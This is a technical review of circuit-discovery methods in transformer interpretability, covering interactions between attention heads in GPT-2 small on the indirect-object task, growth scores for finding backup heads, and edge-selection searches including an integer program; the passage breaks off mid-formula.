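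Interactions are mostly absent from Tracr models, which researchers use to test circuit discovery. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that every interaction was below 0.00001 in 99 of the 129 compiled programs they checked. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Effects are therefore additive unless an operation combines two things that the corruption changes. A selection method that ignores interactions could do well on most of these programs and still fail on a trained model.

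### Which heads each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, replacing all the names in each corrupted prompt with unrelated ones. The table shows some of the results, with effects measured in logit difference. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
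|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
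| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Noising understates the effect of the heads that write the answer. Restoring head 9.9 in an otherwise corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Removing it from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels almost nine tenths of its effect. The four backup heads that resemble name movers also rank lower under noising, at 15–128 compared with 4–12 under denoising.

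Head 9.6, one of the three main name movers, does even worse. Removing it alone raises the logit difference, which puts it third from the bottom in the noising ranking. A method that keeps the highest signed scores would drop it early, but ranking by absolute score puts it ninth. The choice between signed and absolute scores therefore determines whether a small circuit includes this head, and that choice differs between CPR and CMD in the MIB benchmark's code.

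Denoising misses most of the heads that prepare the answer. All nine heads in the duplicate token, induction and previous token groups rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for these heads to act on. It also contains neither Mary nor John, so restoring one of these heads signals which position to avoid but leaves the name movers with only the wrong names to copy.

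Corrupting the prompt by swapping its two names, rather than using unrelated ones, removes most of the interactions but leaves none of the four induction heads in the noising top 26. Even head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names, would be missed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing all the names to find every relevant component, and making narrower changes to isolate one property. On IOI, changing all the names exposes the most heads but also produces large interactions.

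These averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Removing groups of heads

Interactions between groups of heads can be even larger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result.

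This happens because the net effect of the other 118 heads reverses when the circuit is ablated. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so on balance they favour the correct name. Once the circuit has been ablated, ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they then favour the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is the first effect minus the second, −2.52.

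On these figures, the circuit has a faithfulness of 1 − 1.44/3.68 = 0.61 and a "kill" of 4.75/3.68 = 1.29. The two measures would be equal if effects were additive.

The signs of the interactions between pairs of heads follow the convention for joint removals, so a negative interaction means that each head matters less once the other is removed. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative interactions. The strongest is −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Negative interactions are expected between components on the same path, because their individual scores count the same effect twice.

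Positive interactions are harder to interpret because they can occur either when a backup head takes over or when a harmful head loses its input. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive interactions, although these heads do not back each other up. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that the negative name movers do. For example, the noising effect of head 10.7 changes from −1.25 to −0.62.

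A head's interaction with the rest of the model is no better at identifying backups. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers interact negatively with the rest of the model but barely respond when the name movers are removed.

Backup also occurs between MLP blocks and on tasks other than IOI. On the task of completing a range of years, removing MLP block 1 alone lowers the metric by 0.374 and removing block 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107. Adding the two individual scores would understate the joint effect by about a fifth.

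### A map of synergy and redundancy

Each of these pairwise interactions describes two heads while all the others are intact. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured pairs under many other conditions. They chose ten IOI heads from five groups. For each of the 1,024 subsets of those heads, they ran the model with the subset intact and the rest of the ten replaced by their mean activations. They used 30 prompts for each of five random seeds.

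For heads i and j, let C be any set of the other eight heads. They compared the gain from adding both heads to C with the sum of the gains from adding each alone. In terms of the metric m, the difference is

Δ(C) = m(C ∪ {i, j}) − m(C ∪ {i}) − m(C ∪ {j}) + m(C).

The pair's synergy is the largest positive value of Δ(C) over all 256 choices of C, and its redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative one. A pair can have both if Δ(C) is positive for some sets of other heads and negative for others, which is possible only if three or more heads interact.

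There is a theoretical reason for the two-number format. Aghilar and colleagues prove that, for an XOR of three inputs, some standard pairwise indices give every pair a score of zero, while others give scores of one quarter, positive or negative. Neither kind of score shows that the output depends on all three inputs together.

The average scores for the main groups of pairs were:

| Pair of groups | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
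|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The map mostly fits the circuit. Induction and S-inhibition heads work in sequence and are strongly synergistic, which agrees with the negative interactions Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the same groups. The duplicate token head and the induction head detect the repeated name by separate routes and are redundant. Aghilar and colleagues also describe pairs within a group as mainly redundant, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads.

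Each score is a maximum over contexts, so it measures the strongest interaction between two heads rather than the typical one. The effect of adding a single head also varies widely with which of the other nine are present. Adding head 8.6 raises the logit difference by between 0.32 and 1.82, while adding head 9.6 changes it by between −1.21 and 0.19. Aghilar and colleagues attribute the negative values for 9.6 to its being a backup, but Wang and colleagues class it as a main name mover.

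They also report that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 show almost no effect under ordinary patching but have substantial synergy. The first finding depends on the patching method. Their single-head score, which restores one head while the other nine are ablated, is −0.05 for head 9.9. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the whole prompt and restored the same head, it had the largest effect of any head in the model.

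In an extension to 26 heads, 204 pairs had more synergy than redundancy and 121 had less. The 26 heads leave out three of the backups in Wang and colleagues' circuit and include three heads from outside it. Pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head scored as strongly redundant, with redundancy exceeding synergy by 0.877 on average. Given what removing head 8.6 does to the negative name movers, "redundant" is the wrong word for these pairs. The S-inhibition heads provide input to the negative name movers, and the measure cannot distinguish that from two heads doing the same job.

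### From heads to edges

The same algebra applies to edges. An edge from u to v has a noising effect, a denoising effect and an interaction, just as a head does. The curvature formula also holds, provided that "the rest" includes v's other inputs and everything that reaches the output without passing through v.

The interaction sizes in the table of heads do not carry over to edges. Removing head 9.9 corrupts every edge that leaves it, both the one to the logits and those to later heads such as negative name mover 10.7. An edge-based method scores these edges separately, so it can cut the edge to the logits but keep the one to 10.7, which then still receives the name and suppresses it. Part of what looks like an interaction between 9.9 and the rest of the model may therefore become a difference between the scores of 9.9's outgoing edges.

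In an experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removing the retrieval heads entirely made selected backup heads contribute more. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to those backups left the backups' contribution unchanged or slightly lower. The heads that suppress copying, however, did respond to losing their direct input. Backup in this model therefore depends on an indirect route, which scoring the edge between a retrieval head and its backup would not reveal.

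There is some direct evidence that edges behave like heads in other respects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Shi and others in which knocking out every edge in the model reduced IOI performance less than knocking out the circuit's edges. Chen and colleagues sorted edges into gates by comparing noising with denoising. They report that OR gates typically join several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that the task needs. The head measurements show the same patterns of backup between components with similar functions and dependence between successive steps.

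Edge graphs also include MLP blocks, which most of the head measurements leave intact. Ablating all 144 heads keeps these blocks in place, and Wang and colleagues did not analyse them in detail. They did find that removing any single MLP block after the first usually left GPT-2 small able to do IOI, but removing all of them did not. This is another joint effect that single removals do not predict.

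The other difference is the amount of compute needed. Researchers can test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but the model has more than 500 million pairs of edges. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using interactions between heads to narrow down which combinations to test, but they have not turned this into a selection procedure.

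## Finding backup components by removing the primary ones first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong et al., July 2026) turns the knockout with which Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident into a search procedure. The analyst specifies a primary set S of components already known to do the job. The procedure measures every other component's effect with S in place and again with S removed, then ranks the components by how much their effects grow.

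### The growth score

Write z(A) for the model's logits, one per token in the vocabulary, after removing the components in A. Removing a candidate u changes the logits by

d(u) = z(∅) − z({u}) in the intact model, and

d(u|S) = z(S) − z(S ∪ {u}) once S is gone.

Each of these is a list of about 50,000 numbers for GPT-2 small. To get a single size, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the list, weighting each token by the probability pᵢ that the intact model gives it:

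V(d) = Σ pᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)², where d̄ = Σ pᵢ dᵢ.

Subtracting the average d̄ makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. After averaging V over prompts, the score is

growth(u|S) = V(d(u|S)) − V(d(u)).

The calculation needs no gradients and no right answers. By default, removing a head means setting its output to zero.

Suppose A3 is the primary set in the five-edge example, and we measure the size of an effect as the squared change in output. Switching off A4 doesn't change the output while A3 is on, but changes it by 3 once A3 is off, so A4 scores 9. Every other edge has the same effect in both cases and scores 0. If A1 is the primary set instead, A2's effect falls from 1 to 0, so A2 scores −1. A4 now scores 0, because the procedure finds backups only for the primary set that the analyst supplies.

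### What intact-model scores cannot distinguish

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to a whole class of scores. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal. Take two candidates, a backup with activation b and an irrelevant unit with activation n, both equal to 1 on the prompt. The logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b] w,

where w is some direction that changes the output. The bracket is an OR gate, and n does not appear at all.

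In the intact model q = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is (1 − q)w = 0. The same holds for the irrelevant unit, so any score based on a component's own activation, gradient and single-removal effect must give the two units the same value. Once the primary set is removed, removing the backup lowers the output by w, while removing the irrelevant unit still has no effect.

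The proof applies only to perfectly dormant backups and to scores computed for each component separately. An intact model can still contain evidence about relations between components. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how closely the size of their outputs varied with the size of the name movers' outputs, and this ranking recovered the known backups almost as well as the growth score did. The proof also doesn't cover denoising scores, because they start from a corrupted run.

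### Many interactions in one comparison

After removing S, the cost of also removing u is the joint effect of S and u together minus the joint effect of S alone. Both joint effects expand into single effects and interactions. Every term that leaves out u occurs in both expansions and cancels. What remains is u's own effect plus its interactions with members of S, so

d(u|S) − d(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over all non-empty R ⊆ S.

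With three name movers in S, each candidate has seven such interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. Two measurements per candidate give the sum of all seven. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, that takes 283 evaluations beyond the clean run. Adding up only the pairwise interactions takes 567 and recovers the backups slightly less well. The higher-order interactions therefore matter little in this circuit, and the main advantage of measuring the full sum is that it takes about half as many evaluations.

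Interactions with opposite signs cancel, so the total can be small even when individual interactions are large. The score also compares the sizes of two effects, so a large interaction can lower it. For example, in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, backup head 11.2 has a noising effect of −0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 without the name movers. This interaction of +0.60 is the largest for any of the eight backups, but the square of the head's average effect on the logit difference falls from 0.13 to 0.06. If growth were computed on the logit difference alone, this head would look like the opposite of a backup.

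### Recovering the known backups

On Gong and colleagues' IOI prompts, GPT-2 small scores the right name higher by an average margin of 2.57. Removing the three name movers reduces this margin by only 0.28, and removing the eight backups reduces it by 0.30. Removing all eleven reduces it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the total reduction.

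The test was whether a score could pick out the eight backups from the 141 heads left once the name movers were set aside. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. AtP*, one of the baselines, is a form of attribution patching that blocks gradients through one layer at a time to stop opposing effects from cancelling.

| Where the score is measured | Score | AUC |
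|---|---|---|
| Intact model | Effect of removing the head | 0.603 |
| Intact model | Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Intact model | AtP* | 0.665 |
| Name movers removed | Effect of removing the head | 0.758 |
| Name movers removed | Attribution patching | 0.767 |
| Growth between the two | Attribution patching | 0.911 |
| Growth between the two | AtP* | 0.938 |
| Growth between the two | Effect of removing the head | 0.941 |

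Most of the improvement comes from measuring growth, which subtracts each head's effect before the removal from its effect afterwards. Measuring only the effect afterwards still favours heads that were already important. Using exact effects or gradient estimates makes little difference.

Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking misses some backups near the top of the list, where an analyst would look. The top eight heads include four of the eight backups, and the top twenty include six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raises the AUC to 0.984 and puts all eight backups in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as the default because it has the exact link to interactions and avoids dividing by effects close to zero.

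The labels also favour methods that remove the primary heads first, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads by their direct effect after knocking out the name movers. To check for circularity, Gong and colleagues used the intact model alone to build a second list of heads that attend to the right name and copy what they attend to but contribute little to the output. Three of the five heads on this list were already known backups, and the other two were heads 11.1 and 11.6. The growth score had an AUC of 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for the effect of removing each head from the intact model.

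LayerNorm, another source of self-repair, does not explain the result either. Holding its scaling fixed at the intact model's values raised the AUC to 0.983. The backups kept about four fifths of their growth, while growth among the other heads fell.

Gong and colleagues did not compare their method with denoising, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues' head measurements allow a rough calculation. Excluding the name movers, ranking heads by noising effect identifies the eight backups with an AUC of 0.67, and ranking by denoising effect does so with an AUC of 0.86. Ranking by the absolute denoising effect, which also picks up the harmful head 11.2, gives between 0.94 and 0.96, depending on a few heads whose effects are not listed. Denoising corrupts everything else, including the name movers, so it exposes these backups without requiring a predefined primary set. But it cannot distinguish backups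 from primaries, because the three name movers take the top three ranks. It would probably also perform poorly on backups for earlier steps of the circuit, where it misses most of the main heads.

### Choosing the primary set

Removing any three heads that do about as much damage as the name movers is not enough to find the backup heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in lost margin, size of output change and depth in the model. On new prompts, removing these triples first gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Removing the S-inhibition heads, which belong to the same circuit as the name movers, gave 0.69, and removing the induction heads gave 0.36.

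This is good evidence that the score detects a specific relationship rather than general disruption. It also shows how much the method depends on prior knowledge. An incomplete primary set does no harm here, as one name mover gives an AUC of 0.94 and two give 0.97. Extra heads do more harm, as adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. An analyst who starts from the highest-scoring heads on an unfamiliar task could easily include several that do not belong together, and the procedure would not reveal the mistake.

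### Do the recovered heads complete the circuit?

Gong and colleagues next added the top eight heads to an IOI circuit without backups. They measured how much performance drops in the circuit and in the whole model when the name movers are removed. The difference between the two drops, which they call incompleteness, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 after the heads were added. With eight random heads instead, it was 0.50. Wang and colleagues' full circuit, with all its documented backups, has an incompleteness of 0.30.

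This test is much narrower than Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion because it removes only one subset, the three name movers. A small gap is also weak evidence that the right heads were found. Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though only one was a known backup.

In a second test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the eight selected heads, and compared the margin on each prompt with the margin after removing the name movers and the known backups. The average difference was 0.99 for the heads selected by the growth score and 1.24 for random heads. A difference of 0.99 is large relative to the intact margin of 2.57, and random heads do only slightly worse, although the paper describes the match as close. The match in the full output distribution is more convincing, with a KL divergence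 of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

Nor do the backups account for all of the repair. Gong and colleagues added up what each group of heads writes directly towards the right name, relative to the wrong one:

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.16. Negative name mover 10.7 is probably a large part of the second figure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers changes its noising effect from −1.25 to +0.27. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal from two of the name movers, 10.7 responded seven times as strongly as any other head they could test. When a head stops doing harm, its effect shrinks, so its growth measured on the logit difference would be negative. The score is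 meant to find components that take over a job, and it can miss components that stop opposing that job, although both kinds keep the model's performance up.

### Other mechanisms and models

Only the IOI circuit has labelled backups, so the remaining tests use indirect measures. In one of them, Gong and colleagues removed a primary set and then fixed each remaining head's output at its value in the intact model, which stops that head from compensating. The additional loss measures how much of the compensation comes from that head. The growth score correlated positively with this loss in eleven of twelve combinations of prompt template and primary set, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It was 0.20 for the name movers and 0.03 for the duplicate token heads.

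The other test used repeated sequences of random tokens and covered eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that followed the first time. Each method then chose ten more heads to remove. The table gives the damage from removing all fourteen, as a multiple of the damage when the ten extra heads are chosen at random.

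| Model | Growth score | Single removal | AtP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 |
| Average over model families | 6.70 | 4.20 | 6.86 |

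The growth score beats random selection on all eight models, the result Gong and colleagues emphasise, but it does not clearly beat scores from the intact model. AtP* has a slightly higher average, and the growth score's lead over single removal comes entirely from Qwen. Without Qwen, the averages are 3.55 for the growth score and 4.41 for single removal. The lack of a clear advantage is partly due to the measure, which rewards any head that matters for the task, whether or not it is a backup. These results show that the selected heads are important, but not that the advantage on IOI carries over.

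All of these experiments remove whole attention heads. Gong and colleagues also ran the score on groups of MLP neurons, but only to check that the code works. Applying it directly to GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take about 65,000 evaluations. Gradient estimates did nearly as well on heads, so one could use less compute by running edge attribution patching with and without the primary set and taking the difference. It is not yet known whether that would find backup edges.

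### Do the backups respond to the name movers?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads resembling name movers barely respond when the name movers are removed. This seems hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.941 reported a month later. Head 10.2, which copies both names equally, responds much more.

Ahmad and colleagues' slopes are a third measurement. On IOI, they shifted name movers 9.6 and 9.9 towards the values these heads take on a prompt with the two names swapped, so a negative slope means that a later head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens.

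| Backup head | Attends mainly to | Interaction with the name movers | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | the right name | −0.015 | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | the right name | +0.017 | −0.004 |
| 9.0 | the right name | +0.009 | – |
| 10.6 | the right name | +0.097 | −0.012 |
| 10.2 | both names | +0.260 | −0.084 |
| 11.9 | both names | +0.066 | −0.018 |
| 9.7 | the second "John" | +0.028 | – |
| 11.2 | the first "John" | +0.596 | −0.127 |

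The two sets of measurements largely agree. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 respond most in both, and the slopes for 10.1 and 10.6 are too small to distinguish from zero. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 have no slope because they are in the same layer as the altered name movers and cannot receive their output. Removing the name movers therefore cannot change the output of these two heads, but it can change how strongly later components respond to that output.

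The eight interactions add up to 1.06, and heads 10.2 and 11.2 supply 0.86 of that. The group as a whole therefore backs up the name movers, as Gong and colleagues found, but most of the backup comes from these two heads, which do not closely resemble name movers.

The high AUC is compatible with this. AUC depends on how the heads rank, not on how much they grow, so a backup with a small response can still rank above most of the 133 other heads. Gong and colleagues give before-and-after figures for only one individual backup, head 10.6, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a moderate response there. Without figures for 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, it is unclear whether the two papers disagree about any particular head.

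If they do disagree, an obvious possible cause is the replacement value. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from a prompt with three unrelated names. Gong and colleagues' high AUC doesn't depend on using zeros, since it rose to 0.974 with average activations and 0.961 with randomly drawn ones. But they drew the random activations from any position in other IOI prompts, which is a different intervention from switching to a matched prompt with no repeated name. Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of replacement value can matter on individual prompts. Replacing head 9.6 with its average pushes its signal outside the natural range on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

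The two papers also measure different outcomes and use different prompts. The growth score covers the whole output distribution, and less than 1% of the effect it measures for each backup is on the logit difference between the two names. A head could therefore show strong growth while its effect on that difference stays the same. Gong and colleagues used 96 sentences from one template, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 from Wang and colleagues' larger set.

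The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. That would require testing both kinds of replacement on the same set of prompts and reporting each head's growth for both the logit difference and the full output.

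## Choosing the edges with the highest total score

The growth score requires measuring every component twice and knowing which components to remove first. Most circuit discovery methods avoid both requirements by scoring each edge once and then looking for the set of at most k edges with the highest total score. Researchers have done this search by sorting the edges, by using a greedy search that keeps the circuit connected, and by using an exact solver. The exact solver also tests the whole approach, because if it finds much higher totals but no better circuits, the search was not the main problem.

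### Sorting by score

Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. This keeps edges that work against the task, which sorting by signed score would leave out. On IOI, one such edge runs from a negative name mover to the logits. Hanna and colleagues also sort by absolute score, because they want the circuit to include components that hurt performance.

If effects add up, the circuit's performance falls short of the model's by the sum of the scores left out. Signed sorting makes that sum as low as possible, so it gives the best-performing circuit and suits CPR. CMD rewards a sum close to zero. Absolute sorting suits CMD because it minimises the sum of the absolute scores left out, which limits how far the signed sum can be from zero. But it doesn't account for scores that cancel out. With scores of 4, −4 and 3 and room for one edge, it keeps the 4 or the −4, although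 keeping the 3 would match the model's performance exactly.

### Keeping the circuit connected

Sorting can select edges that have no effect. Suppose a circuit includes an edge out of node u but none into it. All of u's inputs then have their corrupted values, so u produces its corrupted output, and its outgoing edge carries the same value whether or not it is in the circuit. An edge into a node with no outgoing edges also has no effect. Hanna and colleagues prune such nodes and edges until no more can be removed. Pruning does not change the circuit's output, but the removed edges have already used part of the budget.

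To waste fewer edges, Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits node.
2. List every unused edge whose receiving node is already in the circuit.
3. Add the listed edge with the highest absolute score, along with its sending node.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has k edges.

This search uses only the fixed scores and never runs the model again, unlike the greedy search in the five-edge example. Every node it adds has a path to the logits, but some may have no path from the token embeddings. Searching forwards from the embeddings would instead guarantee each node a path from the embeddings, but not one to the logits.

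Hanna and colleagues found that backward search gave more faithful circuits than sorting, but it can still fail badly. With plain gradient scores on subject–verb agreement, pruning removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits and left 807 edges in a 1,000-edge circuit. Those scores also underrated the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which is necessary for the task.

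A four-edge graph shows how both methods go wrong. One path runs from the input through a to the logits, and its edges score 1 and 3, in that order. The other path runs through b, and its edges score 5 and 2. The budget is two edges.

| Method | Edges kept | Total score | Left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | input→b, a→logits | 8 | nothing |
| Backward greedy search | a→logits, b→logits | 5 | nothing |
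| Best connected set | input→b, b→logits | 7 | both edges |

Among circuits of at most k edges, the best connected one is as good as the best overall, because pruning disconnected edges leaves the output unchanged. An edge out of a node contributes nothing without at least one edge into that node, and requiring a connected circuit corrects for this interaction, which separate edge scores miss. The correction is weak because a single incoming edge satisfies the requirement, even if that edge carries little.

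The search becomes harder because sorting the edges by score no longer solves the problem. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the exact version is NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### The integer program

Nikankin and colleagues gave the problem to a solver for integer linear programs. These are problems in which one chooses whole numbers to maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints. Let xₑ be 1 if the circuit includes edge e and 0 otherwise, and let yᵥ be 1 if it uses node v. The program is to

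maximise Σ a(e) xₑ, summed over all edges,

subject to these constraints:

- Σ xₑ ≤ k, so the circuit stays within budget.
- y = 1 for the embeddings and for the logits.
- For an edge e from u to v, xₑ ≤ yᵤ and xₑ ≤ yᵥ, so a selected edge brings in both its nodes.
- Every used node except the logits has at least one selected edge going out.
- Every used node except the embeddings has at least one selected edge coming in.

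The last two constraints apply to individual nodes, but together they ensure that every selected edge lies on a complete path from input to output. From any selected edge, one can step back to a selected edge into its sending node, and keep going back this way. The graph has no loops, so the walk must end, and it can only end at the embeddings. The same argument in the other direction leads to the logits.

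For CMD, the program presumably maximises the total absolute score, as the benchmark's own ranking does. The published formula does not mark the difference.

### What a high total guarantees

Let S(A) be the sum of the scores in a set A of removed edges, and D(A) their joint effect, as before. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any set that a circuit within budget could leave out. Let A be the set that signed sorting leaves out and A* the set that the best circuit of the same size leaves out. Then

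D(A) ≤ S(A) + ε ≤ S(A*) + ε ≤ D(A*) + 2ε.

The outer steps use the assumption about ε. The middle step holds because sorting leaves out the edges with the lowest scores, so no other set of the same number of edges has a lower total score. The circuit chosen by sorting is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best circuit.

The factor of two is unavoidable. If two edges both score 1 but have true effects of 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and the circuit has room for only one, sorting by score may keep the one with the smaller effect and lose the full 2ε.

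The same three steps work for connected circuits if the search finds the one with the highest total score, as an exact solver does. If a greedy search falls short of that total by g, the bound becomes 2ε + g. An exact solver removes g but doesn't change ε, so when ε is much larger than g, there is little reason to expect the solver to find better circuits.

In the five-edge example, ε is 3, because discarding both OR edges lowers the output by 3 while their scores add up to 0. The bound on the shortfall is then 6, compared with an actual shortfall of 2.5. Because 6 is more than the model's entire output of 4.5, the bound guarantees nothing.

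The bound is also of little practical use for a real model. Hanna and colleagues report a logit difference for GPT-2 small on IOI of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. To guarantee a faithfulness within 0.1 of the best, ε would have to be below 0.19. A small circuit leaves out around 32,000 edges, so if all the errors had the same sign, they would have to average less than six millionths. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but there is no guarantee that they cancel enough to bring the total below 0.19.

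The bound is more useful for separating the possible causes of failure:

D(A) − S(A) = [Σ D({e}) − Σ a(e)] + [D(A) − Σ D({e})].

The left bracket is score error, the difference between the estimates and the exact effects of removing each edge alone. The right bracket is interaction. Better estimates of single-edge effects can reduce score error to zero, but they don't change the interaction.

### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

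Nikankin and colleagues used the integrated-gradient scores of Hanna and colleagues, known as EAP-IG, which average the gradient over several mixtures of the clean and corrupted prompts. Let gᵥ(α) be the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input when each token embedding is a fraction α of the way from its corrupted to its clean value. With n steps, the score is

a(u→v) = (z(u) − z′(u)) · (1/n) Σ gᵥ(s/n), summed over s = 1 to n.

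Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three worked nearly as well. Researchers who use integrated gradients to explain how a model depends on its inputs usually take 20 to 300 steps.

EAP-IG often gives more faithful circuits than the plain gradient, but greater accuracy in estimating single-edge effects does not fully explain this. Its errors are only slightly smaller, and its ranking of all edges agrees less with exact patching. It does better on the edges that matter most. Its linear correlation with the exact effects is above 0.8 on all six tasks, and it identifies more of the top 50 edges.

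The five-edge example suggests another advantage. If we build the gates from ReLUs, as Chen and colleagues did, and move all five edges from off to on together, the AND gate has a slope of 1 only in the second half of the move, so A1 and A2 score 0.5 each. The OR gate has a slope of 3 only in the first half, so A3 and A4 score 1.5 each. A5 still scores 0.5. These scores add up to the full output of 4.5, while the exact noising scores add up to only 2.5. They are wrong for four of the five edges as estimates of single-edge effects, but they lead to a better circuit. The top three edges are A3, A4 and one of the edges tied at 0.5, which give an output of 3 or 3.5. The top three by noising score give 1.5, and the best possible three give 4.

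EAP-IG mixes the two prompts at the input, so the other edges are partly corrupted when it takes its gradients, and the scores reflect some of the interactions. Hanna and colleagues tested a simpler variant that averages the gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks, which supports this interpretation. The gradient at the corrupted prompt estimates the denoising effect, so the variant is essentially the combination of noising and denoising that Chen and colleagues later proposed.

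### Higher totals without better circuits

Nikankin and colleagues compared the program with backward greedy search using the same EAP-IG scores. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion. The tasks were IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (MCQA) and grade-school science questions (ARC-Easy). In early experiments the program "significantly outperformed" greedy search at maximising the total score, although the paper gives no figures for this. The validation results for the circuits were:

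| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, program | CPR, greedy | CPR, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0411 | 0.0370 | 2.930 | 2.915 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.0254 | 0.0242 | 2.255 | 2.193 |
| Gemma, IOI | 0.0564 | 0.0646 | 5.441 | 5.349 |
| Qwen, MCQA | 0.1403 | 0.1348 | 1.242 | 1.384 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 0.1234 | 0.1253 | 1.822 | 1.824 |
| Gemma, ARC-Easy | 0.0417 | 0.0477 | 1.922 | 1.920 |

The program improved CMD in three of the six settings and CPR in two. All three CMD improvements were on the two smaller models. Averaged over the six settings, both measures got very slightly worse.

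Two changes to the inputs of the search had larger effects. One is a filter for edges whose scores have an unstable sign. Nikankin and colleagues drew ten resamples of the training data and found that 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on IOI, and 6.5% of Qwen's on MCQA, had positive scores in some resamples and negative scores in others. They computed a confidence interval for each edge,

μ ± 1.96 σ/√10,

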